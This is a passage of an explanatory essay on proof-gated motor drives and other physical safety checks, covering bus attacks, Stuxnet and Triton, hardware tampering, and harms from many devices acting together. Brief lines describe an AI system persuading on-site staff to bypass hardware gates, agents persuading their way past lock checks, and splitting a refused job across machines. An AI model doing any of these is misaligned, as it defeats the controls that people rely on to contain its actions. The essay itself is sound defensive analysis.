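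The times for the bus and the drive come from *AthenaZero* (Morgan, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which describes a two-armed research robot that can throw a baseball at over 30 metres per second. One bus carries commands to all the robot's drives 1,000 times a second. Each drive updates its position and speed control 4,000 times a second and its current control 16,000 times a second. A drive that ran a check before every current update would have 62.5 microseconds for each one.

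### Close to the motor or close to the task

A check close to the motor is hard to bypass but has little information. A drive with only its own sensors can enforce a speed limit, but it can't keep the cart off a wall, because the wheels' speeds and currents are the same half a metre from the wall as on an empty floor. A check in the planner can use the map, but anyone who can write to the bus can bypass it.

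*What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, a 2026 survey, cites work by Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showing that attackers who reach a car's CAN bus can reliably send commands that override the driver's. In 2015 the two researchers took control of a Jeep over the mobile phone network, and its maker recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

A check placed high in the control system also needs commands in a form it can evaluate. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid robot run by three neural networks. A slow one interprets the scene and outputs goals as lists of numbers with no fixed meaning. A faster one turns these into a target for each joint 200 times a second, and a third sends commands to the actuators 1,000 times a second. A rule about position or force can't be applied until the second network produces the joint targets.

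At the level of drive commands, the check has to cover the whole message. Each command to a drive in the baseball robot contains a position, a speed, an extra torque and two settings for how hard the motor should correct errors. A check that read only the position would accept a message that kept the position unchanged but added a large torque.

Many robots already have simple limits near the motor. *Biconvex Optimization for Smooth Minimum-Time Trajectories around Convex Obstacles*, a 2026 paper on planning fast movements, describes a robot arm driver that caps each joint's speed and acceleration and sets the commanded speed to zero if no new command arrives for 10 milliseconds. But these limits apply only to commands that pass through the driver program. *From bits to atoms* (2026) reports that attackers who take over the motor drive's software can disable its limits and defeat higher-level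 collision avoidance. A proof checker in the drive would need to run where that software can't change it.

#### Splitting the check

The proof-gated cart makes up for the drive's lack of information by sending it the scanner's readings, but the drive then needs a faster processor and signed readings. Engineers could instead split the check. A small processor next to the planner would check the proof for a whole path and attach a cryptographic tag to each wheel command in that path. The drive would only have to verify the tag, and messages injected on the bus would have no effect. But the drive would obey any command the tagging processor approved, so it should still have its own speed limit.

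*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) recommends two gates, one that screens plans and one that constrains motor commands, because some plans are dangerous even when each movement is harmless on its own. For example, a robot that hands a kitchen knife to a toddler may never exceed a speed or force limit.

The lowest-level check is a switch that cuts the power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a conventional robot cell in which two monitored contactors (heavy-duty relays) do this. Their calculated rate of dangerous failures is 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ an hour, or about one in 79,000 years of operation. The switch needs only a signal to stop, and no information about the task. But a humanoid that loses power falls over, so the stop signal has to go to the software that keeps it balanced.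 The last safeguard therefore sits higher in the control chain, in software that runs on an ordinary computer without a safety certificate.

### Checks in a protected part of the processor

Many processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, where code can run out of reach of ordinary software. Even an attacker who controls the operating system shouldn't be able to change that code. Engineers can therefore run the check on the control computer without trusting everything else there.

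*You Can't Always Check What You Wanted* (Hasan and Mohan, 2023) presents a system of this kind called SCATE. When the control software issues a motor command, the processor switches to the protected area, which checks the command against the designers' rules. For example, if a rover has drifted left of the line it should follow, the valid command is to turn right. These checks are runtime filters, since the commands carry no proofs.

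Switching was too slow for SCATE to check every command. On a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer running Linux, each switch took about 66 milliseconds. The rover's controller issues four commands every 200 milliseconds, but checking all four took 261 milliseconds. SCATE therefore checks a random selection in each cycle, using game theory to set the odds so that an attacker can't predict which commands will go unchecked.

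Hasan and Mohan ran 1,000 trials on each of four machines. The delays below are the extra time SCATE needed to detect the attack, compared with checking every command.

| Machine | Test attack | Commands checked per cycle | Average extra delay | Extra delay, 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground rover | Sets one wheel motor to a high speed | 2 of 4 | 0.2 s | 0.6 s |
| Drone flight controller | Sends a wrong signal to one propeller motor | 2 of 5 | 0.4 s | 1.6 s |
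| Robot arm | Stops the arm from returning to its start position | 2 of 4 | 0.75 s | 3 s |
| Syringe pump | Injects more fluid than permitted | 3 of 7 | 0.6 s | 2.4 s |

SCATE used 30 to 47 percent less processor time than checking every command, but 1.5 to 3.2 times as much as no checking. All four controllers met their deadlines with SCATE but missed them when they checked every command.

Hasan and Mohan argue that inertia makes the delays tolerable, because a drone doesn't lose all its height the moment its propellers stop. That is reasonable for the average delay, in which a falling drone drops about 0.8 metres, but in a delay of 1.6 seconds it would drop 12.5 metres. Inertia doesn't help with a syringe pump, where a single unchecked command may be enough to deliver a harmful extra dose.

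Random checking also wouldn't work for a proof gate, because a single unchecked command breaks the induction that keeps the cart off the wall.

The time needed to switch into the protected area and back depends heavily on the chip and the software around it. *CyFence* (Longari, Pozone and colleagues, 2025) built a similar check for anti-lock brakes on a small microcontroller without Linux. Switching there and back took 12 microseconds. The check itself took 15 microseconds with a prepared table and 490 without one, in a control cycle of 5 milliseconds. A device with a chip like this has time to check every command, at least against a simple rule.

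The brake check compares wheel slip with the range a healthy controller would produce. In a simulated stop from 126 km/h, an attack that made the wheels skid lengthened the braking distance from 62.9 to 90.7 metres. With the check, which switched to a backup controller after 0.18 seconds, the distance was 63.9 metres. Subtler attacks took up to 0.88 seconds to detect but did less harm.

Longari and colleagues assume that data arriving over the car's network is genuine, so someone who injected false messages there could still mislead the check. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill*, a 2026 paper on AI agents that operate things like door locks, puts the check with the software that owns the lock. Other agents can't persuade their way past it, but the design also doesn't cover an attacker who takes over the computer running that software. In the car design in *Governable AI* (2025), a separate controller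 with a security chip is the AI system's only connection to the steering, motors and brakes. The AI can't bypass the controller as long as no other cable leads to those parts.

### Checks on the order of commands

Some attacks consist entirely of ordinary commands in a harmful order. *Towards Provable Security in Industrial Control Systems Via Dynamic Protocol Attestation* (Amorim, Kann and colleagues, 2024) mentions a 2014 attack on a steel mill, in which the attackers violated a blast furnace's required shutdown sequence and caused immense damage. A limit in a single motor drive wouldn't detect this, because each drive receives only its own commands.

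Their own example is a model warehouse with nine bays, where the command "store an item" is harmless unless every bay is full, when it causes a collision. The researchers described the permitted sequences of commands in F*, a programming language that can also check proofs, and proved that none of them leads to a collision or a search for a missing item. A program between the controller and the hardware drivers compares the actual commands with the permitted sequences and triggers a fail-safe if they differ. The proof covers the design of the sequences, but the program that enforces them is handwritten.

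In a software version of the warehouse, this check raised the average delay of a command from 0.145 to 0.190 milliseconds, or 31 percent. The number of messages the system handled in 30 seconds fell from 191,250 to 145,054. This slowdown matters little in a warehouse that moves a few items a minute, but the check's position also creates weaknesses. The check depends on a record of which bays are full, and that record would be wrong if somebody put an item in by hand. Amorim and colleagues also assume that doing nothing is always safe. That assumption fails for a controller that has to switch something on and off at precise intervals, and they suggest moving such timing into the drivers.

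In a newer version, described in *From High-Level Types to Low-Level Monitors*, Amorim, Gazzillo and colleagues (2026) generate a monitor for the radio link to a drone. It checks the messages that upload a flight plan over MAVLink. An earlier bug in ArduPilot, a widely used autopilot, could leave a drone with fewer waypoints than the ground station had announced, so it flew a mixture of its old and new plans. The monitor requires the right number of waypoints in the right order. In simulation it added about 4 microseconds to a relay that took 9. The researchers have not yet formally proved that the generated monitor accepts only permitted sequences.

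Operators can add this monitor without changing the drone's software, which makes it much easier to adopt. But the drone then enforces nothing itself, so a message that reached it by another route would go unchecked.

### Stuxnet and Triton

The Stuxnet malware attacked the controllers between the operators and the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, distinguishes an attack on the centrifuges' pressure from one on their rotor speed. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* reports that, in the speed attack, Stuxnet covertly changed the settings of frequency converters, which control motor speed.

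The malicious code sat between the controller's electrical connections and the plant's own control program, and passed signals back and forth unchanged until certain conditions triggered the attack (passage reprinted by Quotables, 2018). During the pressure attack, the engineers saw a 21-second loop of normal readings, according to a news item on MacSurfer.

A proof checker in the control program would have received forged readings, and the malware could have replaced its approved commands on the way out. A check in the control room would have received the same false data. A fixed limit inside the converters would have been better placed. The malware raised the motors from their normal 1,064 hertz to 1,410, which a converter could have refused regardless of who sent the command. It also slowed them to 2 hertz, which is harder to forbid because a centrifuge passes through low speeds whenever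 it starts or stops. If the plant's controllers could change the limit over the bus, the malware could have changed it too.

The 2017 Triton attack targeted the safety layer itself. Large chemical plants have a separate safety system that shuts the process down when a pressure or temperature passes its limit, whatever the ordinary controllers are doing. The attackers reached this system through the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and tried to install their own code in the safety controllers. Those controllers accept new programs over the network only when a physical key switch is in the right position, and somebody had left it in that position. The attack was discovered because the controllers detected a mismatch between their redundant processors and shut the plant down.

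The safety system was a separate computer, but the attackers could change it from the same network as everything else. Remote updates would give a proof-gated drive the same weakness. A key switch that somebody has to turn by hand before an update would prevent such remote changes. This is practical for 200 carts in one warehouse, but much less practical for a million cars that need an urgent correction.

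### People with tools

An attacker who works only over a network can't rewire anything, so a proof gate in the drive may well stop them, provided that no other cable reaches the motor and nobody can change the specification from outside. An AI system that runs the warehouse from a distant data centre has the same limitation, unless it persuades somebody on site to help.

The cart's owner can open it and replace the proof-gated drive with an ordinary one, or power the motor from another source, without exploiting any flaw in the proof checker. SCATE explicitly excludes attackers with physical access. Tegmark and Omohundro consider them, and their main proposed defense is hardware that detects and reacts to tampering.

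The most direct protection is to seal the proof checker, the power stage and the motor into one unit, so that no exposed wire carries power the checker hasn't approved. Sensors inside could detect changes in temperature, pressure, magnetic fields and so on. Tegmark and Omohundro want a proof that such a device would detect every physically possible attack, but nobody has one, and they accept that an adversary who uses enough energy can probably destroy any hardware. A seal also doesn't stop the owner from replacing the whole unit with another motor that fits.

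Sealing the hardware in resin also doesn't help against a flaw that was there from the start. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack in which somebody adds a hidden capacitor to a chip's design, and a rare instruction gradually charges the capacitor until it opens a back door. They want hardware that people can inspect for such changes, but resin makes hardware very hard to inspect.

Manufacturers could also pair the motor and the drive cryptographically. Each would contain a secret key, and the drive would run only after the motor had proved that it held the right one. This would stop somebody from fitting a motor whose built-in sensor reports false speeds, but not from connecting the original motor to a different drive, because the windings are copper wire and respond to current from any source. Preventing that would require putting the electronics that switch the motor's current inside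 its housing, as in the sealed unit.

A device can also delete its keys when it detects tampering (zeroisation). This doesn't stop the motor either, but the device can no longer prove that it is genuine. The warehouse's lifts and automatic doors could then stay closed to the cart.

Tegmark and Omohundro go further and suggest that actuators might contain fuses or other destructive parts that disable them after an intrusion, which would make a stolen motor useless to a thief. They acknowledge that an attacker could then deny people the use of their machines just by triggering the sensors. Accidents would trigger them too. If each cart had one false alarm in ten years, a fleet of 200 would lose 20 motors a year. The cart would also need a brake that closes by spring when the power fails, in case the fuse blew while it was moving.

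These measures are less useful when the part behind the gate is easy to replace. Motors that fit a warehouse cart are widely sold, and someone who wants a 3D printer without blocking technology can buy an old one. A DNA synthesizer is harder to rebuild, and it needs a steady supply of chemicals. If suppliers shipped the chemicals only for machines that still passed an authenticity check, an owner who opened the synthesizer would eventually run out. That would work only if every supplier took part and nobody resold the chemicals.

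## Can devices that each obey their proofs cause harm together?

Two warehouse carts can crash into each other even if every command they execute comes with a valid proof. Suppose they are 2.30 metres apart in an aisle, driving towards each other at 2 metres per second each. Both controllers send a command to accelerate at 1 m/s² for one control cycle. Each proof treats the other cart as a fixed obstacle, so it uses the braking formula for a wall, which requires only 1.3075 metres of clear floor. Both drives therefore accept the command.

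A tenth of a second later, each cart has travelled 0.205 metres, which leaves a gap of 1.89 metres. Both carts are now moving at 2.1 m/s, and each needs 1.1025 metres to stop. Together they need 2.205 metres, so they collide even if both brake immediately. If both had braked at the start, they would have needed 2.0 metres in total and stopped 30 centimetres apart.

The drives might not brake even now. If the other cart stood still, accelerating for another cycle from 2.1 m/s and then braking to a stop would take only 1.425 metres, so both drives would accept a second cycle of acceleration. They would refuse a third, and the carts would then hit each other at about 1.4 m/s each. A drive that compared the gap with the model's prediction would detect after the first cycle that the gap had shrunk twice as fast as expected, but by then it would be too late to stop before the collision.

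Every sensor and brake in this example works, and every proof is correct. Each proof shows that one cart won't touch the other if the second cart stands still, but nothing guarantees that it will.

### Assume–guarantee reasoning

Assume–guarantee reasoning is a method for proving things about systems with many parts. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) traces it to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli. Each part has an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee about its own behaviour, which holds as long as the assumption does. A proof about the whole system must show that the guarantees make all the assumptions true. In the crash, each cart's proof assumed that the other cart wasn't moving, but no guarantee ensured this.

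One correction is to require each drive to treat a line across the aisle, halfway between the carts, as a wall. Each cart is then 1.15 metres from the line. Accelerating needs 1.3075 metres and holding speed needs 1.2, so neither command can be proven safe. Both carts brake and stop 15 centimetres short of the line. Both could accelerate only if the gap between them were at least 2 × 1.3075 = 2.615 metres.

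Both drives must use the same line. If each drive placed the line at half the distance its own scanner measured, and both scanners read 10 centimetres too far, the carts' shares of the aisle would overlap by 10 centimetres. To prevent the overlap, the drives can subtract the possible error from their readings or use a line fixed on the warehouse map.

The guarantees about the line don't depend on each other, because each cart can stay behind it whatever the other does. Other guarantees can be circular. Suppose each proof shows only that its cart stays on its side if the other cart does. Both statements are true if both carts stay, but also if both cross, so together they don't prove that either cart stays on its side.

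Adding time to the statement solves this. Each proof must show that if the other cart has stayed on its side in every cycle so far, this cart will stay on its side in the next one. If both carts start on their own sides, neither can cross first, and they can't cross in the same cycle.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) deals with circularity by checking all the guarantees at once. The software looks for a set of states in which no guarantee is broken and every permitted combination of actions leads to a state in the set. A group that starts in this set never leaves it. This is the induction that kept a single cart off the wall, applied to the whole group.

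Guarantees that depend on other devices are worth the trouble because they permit more actions. In one of Adalat and colleagues' examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the combination of two 1s is unsafe. Two carts at a doorway wide enough for one face the same problem, with 1 meaning "go". If each cart's action must be safe whatever the other does, neither can ever go through. If one cart's specification makes it wait, the other can go. In three of the paper's six simulated environments, including a robot warehouse, there was no set of rules for the chosen specification that was safe whatever the other agents did.

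A guarantee also has to be enforceable. The first cart's proof can rely on the second cart staying behind the line only if the second cart's drive refuses any command to cross it. The first cart's drive also needs evidence of this, such as a signed message. A forklift with a human driver provides no such evidence. On public roads, the safety proofs for Pek and Althoff's BMW instead assumed that other road users would obey traffic law.

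### Appliances that switch on together

The supply of electricity has to match demand at every moment. When demand exceeds supply, the frequency of the alternating current falls below its normal value, which is 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. If the frequency falls too far, power stations disconnect to protect their equipment, which makes the shortage worse.

A proof-gated water heater might have a specification that the water never gets too hot. A command to heat a cold tank meets it. But if 100,000 heaters of 5 kilowatts each receive that command in the same second, demand jumps by 500 megawatts, even though every heater has a valid proof. This could happen without an attacker if the controllers all respond to the same drop in the price of electricity.

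In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) simulated an attacker who has taken over many household appliances and switches them on together. In a nine-node model of the western American grid with 315 megawatts of demand, a 30 percent jump in demand made every generator disconnect. That jump would take about 90,000 air conditioners or 18,000 electric water heaters. In a detailed model of the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, a 1 percent jump, or about 210,000 air conditioners, overloaded lines, which failed one after another until 263 were out and 86 percent of demand had no power.

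These results were probably too pessimistic. *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) tested similar attacks on a model of a real North American grid with more than 5,000 nodes, and included the grid's automatic protections. The most important protection disconnects groups of customers, but not hospitals, when the grid's frequency falls too low.

| Sudden change in demand | Air conditioners needed | Result in the simulation |
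|---|---|---|
| 1 percent increase | About 822,000 | The frequency dipped slightly and settled |
| 10 percent increase | Over 8 million | The protections cut 5 percent of demand, and the frequency settled |
| 30 percent increase | About 24 million | Parts of the grid ran at different frequencies, and the protections cut up to 25 percent of demand |
| 30 percent decrease | About 24 million | A quarter of generation disconnected, and the frequency returned to nearly normal |

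None of these attacks caused a general blackout. Huang and colleagues repeated a test on the nine-node model with a 15 percent jump in demand. Without the protections, every generator disconnected. With them, the grid lost 15 percent of its demand and recovered. Huang and colleagues suspect that the Polish model didn't meet the standard rule that a grid must survive the loss of any single component. The earlier simulation also removed overloaded lines immediately, while real lines can carry an overload for some time.

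Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah (2022), in *MaDIoT 2.0*, confirmed that indiscriminate switching rarely causes a blackout but found that targeted switching succeeds more often.

Smaller grids can absorb less of a sudden change in demand. *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (Maksud and Lakshminarayana, 2025) models Britain's grid with about 40 gigawatts of demand. In the model, a sudden increase of about 1,030 megawatts, or 2.6 percent, is enough to trigger automatic disconnection of customers. Adding 500 megawatts of fast-acting batteries raises that threshold to about 1,540 megawatts.

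A proof about each device's own temperature or battery wouldn't limit how many devices switch at once. Sweden's grid is designed to withstand the sudden loss of up to 1,450 megawatts of generation. *The Dark Side of Flexibility* (Myrén, Afzal and Asplund, 2025) cites a 2023 report that expected the country's flexible devices, such as batteries, heat pumps and car chargers, to reach 1,747 megawatts in 2025 and 8,000 by 2030. In April 2023, the grid withstood more than its design standard when a fault removed 2,130 megawatts. The frequency fell to 49.3 hertz within eight seconds, but reserves restored it without disconnecting customers. By 2030, the flexible devices could amount to nearly four times that loss.

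### Blocked roads and divided jobs

Driverless cars can block a road without causing a collision or breaking the law. Suppose one car has a fault and stops in its lane, and another stops beside it. An ambulance can't get past, even though each car has a valid proof that it won't hit anything. Someone who controlled 20 cars could do this deliberately.

Engineers could add a rule that a car may choose to stop only if at least 3 metres of the road's width stays free. If the cars arrive one after the other, the second car's scanner detects the first, and the second car drives on. But if both arrive together, both scanners detect a free lane, and both cars stop. Each proof assumes that the other lane will stay free, which is the same mistake as in the example of the two carts. The rule also can't cover a car that stops because it has no acceptable command, since stopping is its fallback.

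A customer can also split a forbidden job into parts that are each allowed. Suppose a machine correctly refuses to make a certain object, so the customer orders its pieces from five workshops. Each workshop's machine can prove that its own piece isn't the forbidden object. Even a single machine could make all the pieces if it checked each job separately.

Catching this requires a shared record of who ordered what, and whoever keeps the record would see customers' designs. The record would also be hard to search, because a million jobs a day contain about 500 billion pairs. Many of the matches would be false alarms, since most pieces have ordinary uses. A factory with an approved list of 200 parts has only 19,900 pairs to check, although there are about 1.3 million combinations of three.

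### What the remedies cost

#### Worst-case assumptions

A device can assume the worst about everything around it, but it then needs more room. Under the verified rule for robots among moving obstacles, a cart moving at 2 m/s needs about 1.3 metres of clear space before it may accelerate towards a wall. If the obstacle could approach at up to 3 m/s, the cart needs about 4.8 metres. Even then, the proof shows only that the cart will have stopped before anything reaches it, so a moving obstacle can still run into it.

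Grid operators can leave a similar margin. *Protecting the Grid Against MAD Attacks* describes ways to set the generators so that no line overloads immediately after a sudden change in demand. In tests on a model of the New England grid, protection against a 9 percent increase raised costs by about 6 percent, according to Route Fifty (2019). This remedy requires no changes to the appliances, so it also works against old ones that nobody can update.

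#### Reserved space or time

The line across the aisle reserves space. Reservations are simple to check, but they leave space empty. If each cart has to reserve a whole 30-metre aisle and drives at 2 m/s, the aisle can take at most 240 carts an hour. Reserving it in 5-metre sections would let several carts follow one another, but each cart would need six reservations instead of one.

*Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) proves that, in a system where robots reserve their paths, no two robots ever overlap, however long each motion takes. Each robot stays within its last reserved path, and the system checks every new path against existing ones and against robots standing at the end of their paths. The proof covers any number of robots on a route network that passes certain tests, including one for having enough places for the robots to stand. It assumes that the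 software carries out its safety checks correctly.

Time slots would tolerate delays less well than reserved paths. If a cart takes 12 seconds to clear a junction it has reserved for 10, the next cart may already be on its way. A reserved path has no deadline, but a robot that breaks down keeps its path reserved, and the others have to go around it.

Reservations can also cause a standstill, for example if four carts meet at a crossing and each waits for the one on its right. The path system always stores a recovery plan that returns all the robots to a core network of routes. From there, it can serve the robot whose goal has been pending longest.

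These guarantees don't cover objects that make no reservations. In *Collaborative-Online-Learning-Enabled Distributionally Robust Motion Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025), robots with allotted space never collide with one another as long as the planning problem has a solution. For other obstacles, the method guarantees only a minimum probability of avoiding them, and that minimum falls with every time step.

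Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, looked at 330 papers on robot groups and found that 8 percent included any outdoor experiment and only 1 percent tested more than three drones outdoors. Their own outdoor test used eight. Every half second, each drone calculates a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcasts it by radio. If a drone receives a box that overlaps its own, it brakes and hovers.

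The tests included 140 individual drone flights, six of them with the whole group. When the researchers deliberately sent all the drones to the same point, the drones stopped without colliding. The radio was the weak part. On average, each drone received only about 60 percent of the boxes it should have, and the slowest took 2.8 seconds to arrive, which is most of a box's useful life. If losses were independent, a drone would miss eight boxes in a row from a particular neighbour about once in 1,500 tries, leaving it with no current information about that neighbour. Real losses often come in bursts, which makes long gaps more likely.

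The onboard computer could handle the calculations for a much larger group. Phillips and colleagues' formula gives a limit of 3,968 drones, or about 630 with the slower overlap checks they measured in the second round of tests, but they expect the radio network to fail with far fewer drones.

The boxes are also only forecasts. They extend each drone's current motion with some allowance for error, and nothing stops a drone from leaving its box. A proof gate could prevent this by refusing any command that might take the drone outside the last box it broadcast. It would also have to stop the drone whenever the drone had no current box from a neighbour, which might cause many needless stops with this radio.

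#### Shared budgets

A budget suits harm that adds up, such as a drug overdose from two pumps connected to the same patient. If the limit for an operation is 4 grams, giving each pump a fixed limit of 2 grams is safe and needs no communication. But if one pump is idle, the other still cannot give more than 2 grams.

A small computer at the bedside could instead issue signed allowances of half a gram, up to 4 grams in total. Each pump would then accept a dose command only with a proof that the dose fits within its unused allowances. The total stays within the limit even if the connection fails, because each pump can use only the allowances it already has. As in the Carnegie Mellon door prototype, the counter becomes part of the trusted base of every device that uses it.

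Water heaters could stay within a budget without any messages. If each heater's drive stores its own starting minute, spread evenly over a 20-minute period, 100,000 heaters add about 25 megawatts a minute instead of 500 megawatts at once. Few people would notice their water heating up to 20 minutes later. But if the number of heaters doubles, so does the rate, so someone has to count the heaters and adjust the schedule.

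Operators can also limit how many devices a single break-in can reach. *Defending the power grid by segmenting the EV charging cyber infrastructure* (2026) proposes dividing the communication network for electric-car chargers into separate parts. It cites simulations in which this reduced load shedding from the worst attack by up to half.

#### Joint approval

A central server could approve each movement only with a proof that covers all the carts. For 200 carts, that means checking up to 19,900 pairs, which is easy for a computer. The server can send either cart through the doorway first, and old reservations don't keep space empty. But every cart depends on the connection, and whoever runs the server can stop any cart or give its own carts priority. If three companies share the warehouse, either one of them runs the server and the other two have to reveal their plans to a competitor, or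 all three have to trust an outsider.

Adalat and colleagues' software certifies sets of guarantees for the agents jointly before they start, and then each agent follows its own rules without central control. Where there were also rules that were safe whatever the other agents did, the certified guarantees allowed better results on the task. But this was in simulation, one example had only three agents, and the software can choose only among sets it has already certified.

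A group of devices needs new guarantees when its membership changes. *Distributed Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (Ohnemus, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses miniature race cars to test a method that lets vehicles join or leave a platoon. A change may force the group to behave unsafely for a while, but the method guarantees that it recovers. That is acceptable if two cars are briefly too close, but not if two carts are in the same doorway.

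| Remedy | Lost capacity | Communication | Central power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case assumptions | High, with 4.8 metres of room for the cart instead of 1.3 | None | Little, beyond setting the worst case |
| Reserved space or time | Reserved but unused space stands empty | Before each reservation | Moderate if a server settles conflicting requests |
| Shared budget | Unused allowances | Whenever a device needs a new allowance, or none with fixed shares | Whoever sets and divides the total |
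| Joint approval | Lowest | Constant, from every device | High |

Central approval can also make devices fail together. If the server goes down, 200 carts brake in the same second, which does little harm in most warehouses. But if 100,000 water heaters switch off at once because they have no approved command, the grid loses up to 500 megawatts of demand. A safer fallback for a heater is to keep heating until the water reaches its set temperature.
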